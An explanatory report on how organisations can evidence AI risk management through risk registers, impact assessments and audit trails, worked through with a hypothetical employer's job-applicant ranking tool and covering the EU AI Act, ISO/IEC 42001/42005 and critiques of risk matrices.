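# AI risk assessments, impact assessments and audit trails as evidence of risk management

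## What a written AI policy cannot show

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly have to convince regulators, customers and their own boards that they manage its risks. The first document they can usually produce is an AI policy, a written statement of their intentions or requirements for using AI. Such policies tend to list approved tools, forbid certain uses and commit the organisation to values such as fairness, privacy and human oversight.

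Organisations most often offer three further kinds of record to prove that their practice matches their policy. A risk assessment records what could go wrong with a system, how likely and how bad that would be, and what the organisation does about it. An impact assessment records how a system may affect people and society, from their perspective rather than the organisation's. An audit trail records what a system and the people running it did, in time order, so that someone can reconstruct events later. All three are operational records, meaning the dated documents and data that an organisation produces while managing an AI system.

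A hypothetical employer with offices in Europe and the United States receives 40,000 job applications a year, about 160 every working day, and ranks them with a tool bought from a software company. The employer states in its AI policy that it uses AI "fairly and under human oversight". What would show that this is true?

A signed and dated AI policy is useful proof that somebody adopted it on that date, but it cannot show whether staff follow it. The same wording could appear in the policy of a company whose recruiters question every AI ranking and one whose recruiters have never opened a low-ranked application.

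The policy's wording is also too loose to check against evidence until the employer defines its terms. "Fairly" could mean that men and women reach the top of the ranking at similar rates, or that equally qualified people get similar rankings, and a tool can meet one of these standards and fail the other. "Human oversight" could mean that a recruiter reads every application before the company rejects it, or that a manager glances at a monthly summary.

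### From policy to record

A procedure sets out who does what, and when, to carry out the policy. The employer might require a recruiter to open every application in the bottom half of the ranking before the company rejects it, and to confirm or change the tool's placing.

A control is a measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a test, a limit or a human check. In the example, the control is the recruiter's check itself, perhaps backed by a software setting that holds the rejection email until a recruiter confirms it.

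The record left afterwards might be an entry showing that at 10.42 on 14 March a named recruiter opened application 18,207, spent two minutes on it, moved it from 31,000th place to 4,000th and gave a reason.

A written AI policy can't show that a check took place, because it is written beforehand and its text stays the same whether or not the check happens. Carrying out a check may not leave any evidence either. A recruiter who carefully reads 20,000 applications but takes no notes has exercised oversight and can't prove it. Only a record made at the time can show, months later, that the check happened.

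A record can also count against the organisation that keeps it, which is a large part of its value as evidence. Spending two minutes on each of the 20,000 applications in the bottom half would take about 670 hours a year, or about four months of full-time work for one person. If the entries show a recruiter confirming 300 rejections in an hour, the recruiter spent an average of twelve seconds on each. Few people would call that oversight, even though the recruiter followed the procedure.

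The policy and the procedure still matter because they provide a standard for judging the records. A twelve-second review is damning only if the employer has written down what a review consists of.

### Design and operation

Financial auditors faced this problem long before companies sold software for ranking job applicants. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, auditors test the controls they select for both design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would prevent or detect the errors that matter when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if the control works as designed and the person performing it has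 that competence and authority.

Suppose a company requires a second manager to approve every payment above €10,000. The control is well designed, since no single careless or dishonest person can send a large sum alone. An auditor then checks forty such payments from across the year and finds that twenty-nine have an approval dated before the money was sent. The control failed for the other eleven, of which eight have an approval dated several days after payment and three have none.

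A company can also follow a control perfectly and still miss what it is meant to catch. Suppose a second manager must approve every payment above a threshold, but a clerk can avoid this by splitting a €30,000 bill into four invoices of €7,500. The manager may approve every payment above the threshold on time, and the company will have a spotless record despite the flaw in the control.

The PCAOB also ranks the kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily yield. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking alone does not provide sufficient evidence that a control is effective, so an assurance from the employer's head of recruitment is weak evidence. An auditor could learn more by sitting beside a recruiter for a morning, more again by reading the entries that recruiters left, and most by repeating the review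 on a sample of past applications. Reading the policy helps the auditor judge the control's design but provides almost no evidence of how the control operates.

Testing a control over a longer period gives more evidence than testing it over a shorter one. Observing recruiters for a morning in June can't show what they did in February, when two of them were off sick and applications were piling up.

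The PCAOB's standard allows some flexibility about paperwork. An auditor can call a control effective even if it has occasional deviations. Some controls, such as management's operating style, may leave no documents, and in a small company an auditor may rely on observation and informal notes. A missing record therefore does not prove that nothing happened, but it leaves the organisation unable to show that something did, and outsiders find it hard to distinguish undocumented work from work that was never done.

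The PCAOB wrote all this for financial reporting. The distinction between design and operation also applies to AI, but the analogy is weaker in at least one respect, because both are harder to test. A payment either has an approval or lacks one, but whether a ranking is fair depends on a definition that the organisation has to choose and defend. The seller of the tool may also change how it ranks people with an update that the employer barely notices.

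### How many organisations have more than a policy

AI policies have spread quickly among American employers. The employment law firm Littler (2026) surveyed more than 300 US executives, in-house lawyers and human-resources professionals, and 68% reported a formal policy on AI use at work. A year earlier, 38% had reported a specific policy on employees' use of AI, and another 13% had guidelines.

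Fewer employers had procedures to support a written policy. Only 55% had a formal process for reviewing or approving AI tools and uses, and 45% had procedures for checking the companies that sell them AI. Yet 54% already used AI in human resources, as the invented employer does. Lawsuits over recordkeeping, documentation or explainability worried 35%, which Littler attributes to the likely difficulty of showing how an AI-assisted decision was made.

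A review process is still only a procedure, but a poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, came closer to measuring whether controls operate in practice. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 38% of respondents, who worked in fields such as IT audit, governance, cybersecurity and privacy, said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. Each test lets somebody see whether the control works.

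Another 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt a system after a security incident. These answers do not show that the organisations lacked a process, but knowing would be part of the job for many of the people ISACA polled.

Figures on AI assessments depend heavily on how researchers gathered them. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a report from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, covers 2,972 companies worldwide. Of these, 43.7% reported an AI strategy or guidelines, while 72% reported no AI impact assessment of any kind. A policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems was reported by 12.4%, and 2.7% reported a formal register of their AI models.

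The researchers took most of this from public documents, using a language model told to count only explicit statements, so a company that assesses its systems thoroughly but publishes nothing about it would count among the 72%. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the results, and companies could correct their entries. The insurance broker Gallagher asked businesses directly and got a higher figure, with 44% saying they had conducted AI impact assessments, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind*. Differences between the two samples may account for some of the gap, and the rest probably comes from the difference between what companies publish and what they tell a pollster.

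None of this is strong evidence by the auditors' ranking, because nobody examined the records themselves. Littler, ISACA and Gallagher relied on people's answers, and the AI Company Data Initiative relied mainly on what companies chose to make public.

### Three frameworks and the force of each

Organisations that want to go beyond a policy mostly look to three frameworks, which differ considerably in the consequences of ignoring them.

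The EU AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, from practices it prohibits to uses it barely regulates. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their systems.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its requirements concern how an organisation runs its AI work: setting a policy, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, auditing itself and correcting what it finds. The standard is not legally binding in itself, though a customer may require it in a contract. An outside body can audit and certify the organisation, but the value of that certification is disputed.

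The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST organizes it into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify compliance with it.

The AI Company Data Initiative found that only 13% of companies publicly committed to any framework. Of those, 53% named the AI Act, 12% the NIST framework and 10% the ISO/IEC standards on AI.

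The AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. In the running example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The heaviest duties, including documentation, apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first group consists of stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes that the Act lists in an annex. These purposes include employment, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The second group consists of systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A tool that ranks job applicants belongs to the first group.

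These duties do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them a few days earlier. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the high-risk rules to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because the technical standards companies need to comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to assess compliance. The European Commission had wanted the rules to start once it found that the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas recounts.

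A third date, 2 August 2030, is the deadline for public authorities and their suppliers to bring older high-risk systems intended for the authorities' use into line. It was already in the 2024 Act, in the article on systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply. Cooley lists it as a new and later deadline for high-risk public-authority systems in general, which seems too generous a reading.

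For private companies, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, a point the law firm Orrick also stresses in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas, the provider need only have lawfully placed one unit of the same type and model on the market in time, so later buyers of an unchanged version benefit too.

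If the software company put its ranking tool on sale in 2026 and does not significantly change the design, the invented employer could still be using it to rank 40,000 applicants a year in 2029, and the Act's high-risk rules would not require the employer to keep any record of recruiters' checks. Software companies usually update their products within three years, so the employer's duties will depend largely on which updates count as a significant change.

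## AI risk assessments

The invented employer can assess the risks of its ranking tool whether or not a law requires it. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, sets out one detailed method. The government wrote it for its own departments, but a private company could follow the same steps. An organisation sets the scope of the assessment, identifies and scores risks, and compares the scores with the amount of risk it is willing to take. It then chooses a treatment, names an owner, scores the remaining risk and decides what should trigger a review. It enters the results in a risk register, a table with a row for each risk.

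Article 9 of the AI Act and the risk clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 require much of this. Article 9 applies to the provider of a high-risk system, here the software company. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts 18 separate requirements in Article 9, all of which concern the process of managing risk. Either company could choose to follow ISO/IEC 42001.

Neither text prescribes a way to calculate risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) found no specific method of calculation in the European Commission's documents on the Act, from its original impact assessment to its recent guidelines. Organisations therefore have to choose their own scale. The UK government's is typical.

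### Setting the scope and finding risks

The assessors first record which system they are assessing, what it is for, who uses it and whom it affects. The employer's entry would list the version of the ranking tool, the jobs and countries it covers and the recruiters who see its rankings.

A clear description of an AI system makes the later questions in a risk assessment easier to answer. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched 11 employees of a large industrial company use a web tool to classify their own AI systems under the AI Act. Those who could state a system's purpose and setting clearly were more confident in their answers, while those with broad or unfinished systems often struggled. Of another 67 employees who used the tool on their own, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. A risk assessment leaves the assessor far more to decide than this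 classification, which only requires choosing among a handful of legal categories.

The UK government recommends identifying risks with a team from several disciplines and a list of questions in nine categories: financial, legal and regulatory compliance, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability and governance, contestability and redress, technical robustness, security, and risks to people and the environment. One fairness question is whether any variable in the data could stand in for a protected characteristic. For example, the year of graduation on a job application can stand in for age.

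The government defines a risk as a future event that affects the organisation's own objectives. Article 9 is narrower because it covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but wider because it includes those from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. An overspend on the ranking tool belongs in the employer's register but not in an Article 9 file. ISO/IEC 42001 covers consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, but leaves a fuller account of harm to people outside the organisation to a separate impact assessment.

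### Scoring

The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. The UK government attaches a range of probabilities to each likelihood score and sums of money to each impact score.

| Score | Likelihood | Probability | Impact | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | Under 5% | Negligible | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | Unlikely | 5% to 20% | Minor | £10,000 to £50,000 |
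| 3 | Possible | 20% to 50% | Moderate | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4 | Likely | 50% to 80% | Major | £200,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | Almost certain | Over 80% | Catastrophic | Over £1 million |

Impact can also mean hours of downtime, staff turnover, a rise in complaints or a loss of public trust. If no number is available, the team consults experts and the people concerned and agrees on a sensible score. If one event could have several outcomes, the team either weights them or uses the highest score.

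Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a risk score between 1 and 25. A department may then weight the score by how much that type of risk matters to it.

Since AI projects rarely have much of a track record, the government suggests estimating likelihood by combining past data, model tests, expert judgement and user trials. In practice, the likelihood scores in a new risk register probably depend mostly on judgement, and a 3 may mean little more than that the assessors thought the event neither likely nor unlikely.

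### Appetite, treatment and ownership

Risk appetite is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take. The UK government wants a department's board to approve its risk appetite, and considers defining it the hardest part of the exercise. The government offers five levels, from "averse" to "eager", with a description of each for most types of risk. An organisation that is averse to fairness risks will not take on any AI project that may discriminate unfairly. A cautious one will accept a small chance of significant harm if the benefits are greater and it takes steps to reduce the risk.

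The government warns that teams will have problems without measurable levels of risk appetite. Its own descriptions of appetite contain no numbers, so the employer has to set a numerical limit, which is 9.

The employer's board may not have noticed that, by approving a limit of 9, it agreed to tolerate up to a 20% chance of major harm. A risk with an impact of 4 (major) stays within that limit if its likelihood is no higher than 2 (a chance of up to 20%).

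An organisation needs to treat any risk above the limit, and the government lists four ways to do so: avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. The employer could stop using the ranking tool, add checks, get the software company to agree to pay any legal claims, or carry on as before.

Transferring a risk does the least to protect the people exposed to it. The software company's promise would protect the employer's budget, but the software would still rank older applicants lower. One of the government's examples of transfer is telling users that they rely on a system's output at their own risk. Such a warning mainly changes who takes the blame, though it may also make recruiters more careful.

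Article 9 of the EU AI Act limits a provider's choice of how to treat risks. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers the information and training they need. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance. Both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk must be acceptable in the provider's own judgement.

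Each risk also needs an owner, a named person with the authority and budget to act. The employer's head of recruitment qualifies if they can suspend the tool without asking anyone, but "the HR department" does not. ISO/IEC 42001 requires designated managers to approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which provides useful evidence of ownership.

### One row of the register

The employer's row for age discrimination might look like this.

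| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The tool ranks applicants over 50 lower than comparable younger applicants |
| Category | Fairness |
| Score before controls | Likelihood 3 × impact 4 = 12 |
| Appetite limit | 9 |
| Treatment | Limit the risk |
| Controls | Monthly check of selection rates by age group; human review of a random 5% of rejected applications |
| Owner | Head of recruitment |
| Residual score | Likelihood 2 × impact 4 = 8 |
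| Review | After any update to the tool; when a monthly check finds a gap above the agreed size; at least once a year |

The review triggers follow common practice. The UK government suggests reassessing risks when the underlying model changes, after trial releases and continuously once a service is live. Article 9 requires regular review throughout a system's life, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. The employer's first trigger works only if the contract requires the software company to give notice of updates, since the company may otherwise update the tool without telling anyone.

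### What would justify a 2

The row goes from over the limit to under it only because somebody changed a 3 to a 2. If the employer wants to use the row as evidence that it manages this risk, it needs a reason for that change, and the two controls do not obviously provide one.

The monthly check finds unfair rankings after they have happened. It can shorten the time the fault lasts, and so reduce the number of people harmed, but it does not make the fault less likely. The review of rejected applications has the same limitation, and 95% of rejected applicants never benefit from it. Both controls seem to affect impact more than likelihood. They would reduce the likelihood only if the employer described the risk differently, for example as the tool ranking older applicants lower for more than three months without anyone correcting it.

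Gasiola and colleagues show that the probability of harm depends heavily on how the event is defined. A single use of an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, but the chance that at least one use causes harm during a year can be high. The UK government's probability bands don't specify a period, so whoever fills in the register has to choose one. If the ranking tool has a 10% chance of developing the fault in any given month, the probability score is 2. The chance of the fault developing at least once in a year is about 72%, which raises the probability score to 4 and the residual score from 8 to 16.

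Even if the employer settles on a monthly chance, estimating it will take a long time. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 20%, the employer would need 14 clean monthly checks in a row, or 14 clean years for a yearly chance. This assumes that every check would find the fault if it were there.

A check on a single month's figures may not be reliable. Suppose roughly 3,300 people apply in a month, a fifth of them over 50, and the employer shortlists 8% of the over-50s and 10% of everyone else. It would shortlist 53 people over 50, compared with 67 at the 10% rate, and a difference that small could arise by chance. A standard statistical test would miss the gap about two times in three using one month's figures, but would find it about four times in five using three months' figures together.

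Testing the tool itself would provide better evidence. The employer could run last year's applications through it and compare the rankings of similar people above and below 50, or change only the graduation year on an application and see whether its ranking changes. If the software company then removed graduation year from the inputs and the gap closed, the employer would have good reason to rate the fault as less likely. Later monthly checks would show whether that rating was right.

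An organisation can also lower its risk scores by not looking for harm. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of risk suits the organisation. In one of their examples, a company assigns zero probability to any harm it has not observed, which gives it a reason to collect as little data as possible. An employer that never asks applicants their age, for instance, would have no data to reveal a gap between age groups. As a remedy, Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which could mean a monthly and a yearly figure for the employer.

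Another safeguard is to require evidence for a lower risk score. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) applies this rule to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. Each way a benchmark could fail starts with a likelihood of 1.0, and the benchmark's makers can lower that figure only by showing what they have done about the problem. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) similarly gives the lower strength score to any security control whose status is ambiguous. By that standard, the employer's row should stay at 12 until the employer has evidence for its controls.

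Large AI companies have the same difficulty. One scores hazards from 1 to 64 by combining ratings for frequency, duration, speed of onset, detectability and predictability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company 0% for how precisely it defines this method, because it does not explain how it arrives at the ratings.

### When scores put risks in the wrong order

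Multiplying likelihood and impact scores can rank risks in the wrong order, even when there is good evidence for each score. For example, an employer's budget might face a 49% chance of losing £100,000 and a 51% chance of losing £90,000. Both losses have an impact score of 3. The first risk falls in likelihood band 3 and scores 9, while the second falls in band 4 and scores 12. Under the employer's limit of 9, only the second risk needs treatment, even though its expected loss is £45,900 and the first risk's is £49,000.

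The £3,100 difference is small, and a sensible manager would treat the two alike. The bands can hide much larger differences. A score of 9 covers expected losses from £10,000 (a 20% chance of losing £50,000) to £100,000 (a 50% chance of losing £200,000). The top impact band has no upper limit, so a 4% chance of losing £20 million, with an expected loss of £800,000, scores only 5, compared with 12 for the £45,900 risk.

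In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) argued against this kind of scoring in general. A risk matrix is a grid that turns ratings for likelihood and severity into a priority, and the UK government's product score is in effect a five-by-five matrix. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, fewer than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox concluded that where severe events are rarer than mild ones, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

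Even a risk matrix with four cells can rank hazards worse than chance. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard that is low on both is a low risk, and one that is high on only one is a medium risk. Suppose also that worse events are rarer, so that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a frequency and severity of 0.375 is a low risk, and the product of the two is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 is a medium risk, but its product is only 0.09. Under these assumptions, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one. A manager who always dealt with the medium risks first would therefore be wrong every time, and would do better by tossing a coin, which would be right half the time.

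Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on Canadian data for 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, as the argument requires. The matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order, although its low category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. It misranked risks only when the researchers added four made-up hazards that fitted the pattern in the data. The matrix rated two of these as medium risks, with values of 0.21 and 0.5, but rated a real virus with an estimated value of 10 as low.

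They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice. However, the test was fairly undemanding because none of the 12 infections reached the high-risk categories, where a mistake would matter most.

Others would give up matrices altogether. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, including that the scores are only ranks. A 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high, so multiplying scores has no defined meaning. In the employer's row, a fall from 12 to 8 looks like a reduction of a third. But if likelihood fell from the middle of band 3 to the middle of band 2, the probability would drop from 35% to 12.5%, or by nearly two-thirds.

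Krisper would replace the scores with estimates in real units, which would remove the bands and the trouble at their edges. The employer would estimate ranges for the yearly chance of a discrimination claim and for its cost, simulate thousands of possible years, and draw a curve showing the chance of losing more than any given amount. The board could then state its risk appetite as, say, no more than a 5% chance of losing over £500,000 in a year.

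The estimates would still be partly guesswork, and a simulation can make guesses look more precise than they are. Money is also a poor measure of some harms. The cost of a legal claim measures the employer's loss, and most people who miss out on a job because of their age will never make a claim. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Commission itself considered it impossible to express effects on fundamental rights in money. They argue that the Act's logic is to judge severity first, using ranks if necessary, and then probability. *AI Harmonics* (2025) also defends ranks, arguing that they have given reproducible priorities in fields where numbers were scarce, such as cyber risk.

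Vatanpour and colleagues offer a more modest defence, that scores are only a way to start a discussion. They would keep matrices because filling one in makes staff think about what could go wrong and how prepared they are, but they would not treat the result as the decision. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* likewise presents the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues need treatment first.

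This defence is partly reasonable, but the employer also uses the score, with a limit of 9, to decide whether a risk needs treatment. An outsider who sees the 8 will think the risk is under control. If scores are only prompts for discussion, the evidence is in the notes of the discussion, and the employer should keep them.

How a board is shown the scores may also matter. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 people and found that a matrix was not always better than a short paragraph of text. People compared risks more accurately when the labels grew at the same rate as the quantities they represented, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The UK government's money bands grow four- or fivefold at each step but are labelled 1 to 5.

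### Whether assessors agree

The employer's rating of 2 would be more convincing if a second assessor independently gave the same rating. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment process that gives consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. Research on AI systems suggests that such results are hard to achieve when assessors rate likelihood and severity directly.

In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters for each harm. Their agreement averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Expertise does not necessarily improve agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and only about 16% of the variation in their scores for likelihood of harm came from real differences between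 the responses. The experts disagreed in consistent ways because they held different views of what an AI system should do in that setting.

Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that assessors gave the same hazard in public leisure activities vastly different ratings, and that the spread remained wide even after long reflection. The differences came from the assessors' beliefs and views of the world, so further discussion may not remove them.

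Assessors do better when they answer narrow questions. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) tested this on security threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight raters answered 21 detailed questions about each threat, and the researchers worked out a severity level from the answers. This level matched the original assessor's in 111 of 120 cases.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% of the controls and were within one level of each other on 96.7%. They tended to disagree where documents described a control but nothing they could inspect showed it in use. A one-level disagreement can still matter, since one level accounts for the difference between the employer's scores of 12 and 8.

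People may agree on the order of risks even when they disagree on the scores. The four annotators in *DisaBench* (2026), a study of how language models can harm disabled people, agreed only moderately on severity but ranked the categories of harm almost identically. Each gave the highest ratings to harms close to their own disability, which suggests that a risk register depends partly on who scores the risks. A recruitment team with nobody over 50 might well give the risk of age discrimination a lower score.

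None of these studies had separate teams complete a full register for the same working system, so it is unknown how closely two assessors of the employer's tool would agree. The employer could find out with little effort by having two people score each row before they discuss it, then keeping both scores and the reason for the final one. Seeing that the head of recruitment gave a risk a 2 and an employment lawyer gave it a 3 would be more useful to the board than seeing a 2 with no record of how it was reached.

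## AI impact assessments

An AI impact assessment of a tool that ranks job applicants starts with the applicants, who could miss out on a job if the tool is wrong. The head of recruitment and the employment lawyer who score the tool's risks do not face that harm. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines the assessment as a formal, documented process that covers individuals, groups and societies.

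Many of the people an AI system affects never use it. Only the employer's recruiters log in to the ranking tool, but its results affect 40,000 applicants a year. They also affect people who never deal with the employer, such as a family that depends on an applicant's wages.

### Origins in environmental and data-protection law

The US National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, requires federal agencies to describe the likely environmental effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before they decide whether to go ahead. If the project is a dam, the description covers the effects on people downstream, even if they will never buy its electricity. The agency may still build the dam. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act requires an agency to make an informed decision but doesn't forbid an unwise one, and most AI impact assessments also leave that choice to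 the organization.

Privacy specialists adapted the idea of impact assessments in the 1990s. In 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made a data protection impact assessment compulsory for high-risk uses of personal data. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI impact assessments began as extensions of privacy reviews and later became separate documents. By 2021 there were 38 different methods, and people in the field still disagree about what an assessment should contain.

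### What ISO/IEC 42005 recommends

ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, does require an impact assessment, so an organisation seeking certification can use ISO/IEC 42005 to work out how to do one. The details below on timing and responsibilities come from the final draft of January 2025, which has the same main clauses as the edition published that May.

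The written assessment covers:

- the system's purpose, capabilities, and intended and unintended uses
- its data, algorithms and models
- the places, languages and conditions in which it runs
- the people it affects directly, and others with an interest in it
- its benefits and harms, including those from failures and foreseeable misuse
- measures to deal with them

A manager might use an applicant's score to set a starting salary, which would be an unintended use of the ranking tool. Language matters if the software company developed the tool on English applications and the employer also recruits in Poland. The employer needs the software company's help to describe the data or the model, so a buyer's assessment will probably be least detailed on the technical questions.

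ISO/IEC lets each organisation decide when to assess its systems, but lists changes that should prompt it to consider a reassessment. These include changes in the system's purpose, users, data, performance or surroundings, in the law or a contract, and in who has an interest in the system. The organisation should finish any new assessment before making the change.

A change in the outside world can matter as much as a software update. A compliance expert told Bogucka and colleagues that a national system for estimating people's chances in the labour market became unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic. The system's documented limitations did not include such a risk.

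An organisation can use a short version of the impact assessment to decide which systems need a full one. It should then write down what it counts as high-risk. The short version saves work, but someone has to judge how serious the effects are before anyone has spoken to the people concerned.

ISO/IEC suggests that those responsible for the assessment talk to research, sales, security, operations and legal staff, labour representatives, and "other relevant interested parties". Labour representatives speak mainly for existing employees. Nobody named on the list speaks for applicants, so the employer would have to find people who can, such as recently rejected applicants, a disability charity or advisers at a job centre.

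### The ranking tool from an applicant's side

The main part of the employer's assessment might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| People directly affected | 40,000 applicants a year, about 8,000 of them over 50 |
| Groups to examine separately | Over-50s; disabled people; people with career breaks; people with foreign qualifications |
| Others affected | Applicants' families; recruiters who work from the ranking |
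| Main harm | Wrongful rejection, leading to lost pay and longer unemployment |
| Possible scale | 160 over-50s a year wrongly left off the shortlist |
| Reversible? | Rarely, once someone else has the job |
| Route of appeal | A named contact in the rejection email; an explanation; correction of wrong data; review by a recruiter who did not make the first decision |

The figure of 160 assumes that the employer shortlists 8% of over-50s and would shortlist 10% if the tool treated them fairly. If the employer hires one in ten of the people it shortlists, 16 of the 160 would have got a job. If each of them takes four months longer to find work and would have earned €3,000 a month, together they lose €192,000 a year. The employer fills the vacancies with other people and would notice no loss unless someone sued.

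The harm to one applicant can also extend beyond one employer. If ten employers use the same tool and it misreads a woman's career break, that one fault may get her rejected ten times. Each employer sees one ordinary rejection, and only the software company could spot the pattern.

The appeal process has to work quickly. If an employer fills a vacancy in three weeks, an applicant who asks for a review after four may win it too late to get the job. The assessment should therefore specify what an applicant receives if an appeal succeeds, such as a guaranteed interview for the next similar job.

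In public services, the gap between the organisation's risk and the individual's can be even wider. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. If it led a caseworker to wrongly refuse someone €1,000 a month, the claimant would lose €12,000 over a year and perhaps their home.

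The Dutch city saves €12,000. If the claimant complains and wins, the city mostly pays what it already owed, plus some staff time. That loss would score 1, or negligible, on the UK government's five-point scale of financial loss. The city labels Avola as high-risk, a rating it could not have reached by counting its own losses.

### Six legal forms

Lawmakers and governments have made impact assessments mandatory in several ways. As of December 2026, five of the six requirements below are in place, though one of them does not apply yet. Colorado repealed the sixth before it took effect.

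| Form | Who must do it | When | Main questions | Who sees it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR data protection impact assessment | Organisations that decide why and how to use personal data | Before high-risk processing | Is the processing necessary and proportionate? What are the risks to people's rights? | The organisation; the regulator in some cases | In force since May 2018 |
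| AI Act fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Before first use | Whom could the system harm, and how? What happens if it does? | The market surveillance authority | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | During design and again before launch | How serious and reversible are the effects? | The public | Compulsory since 2020 |
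| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Before using high-impact AI | What are the purpose, data, likely effects and costs? | The agency; the White House budget office on request | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| California's risk assessment | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Before processing, then at least every three years | Do the privacy risks outweigh the benefits? | The state privacy agency gets a summary, and the full text on request | In force since January 2026; existing processing has until the end of 2027 |
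| Colorado's 2024 impact assessment | Deployers of high-risk AI | Yearly and after major changes | Does the system risk discriminating? | The attorney general on request | Repealed in May 2026 |

For a private employer, the two that matter are the GDPR's and California's, both of which come from privacy law.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Its listed examples include systematic and extensive automated evaluation that leads to decisions with significant effects on people. Ranking job applicants almost certainly qualifies, so the employer should have assessed the tool before using it to rank any European applicants.

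The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. The employer must seek the views of applicants or their representatives "where appropriate", which gives it wide discretion over whether to consult them. The GDPR does not require the employer to publish the assessment. If a high risk remains after safeguards, the employer must consult the regulator before it starts the processing.

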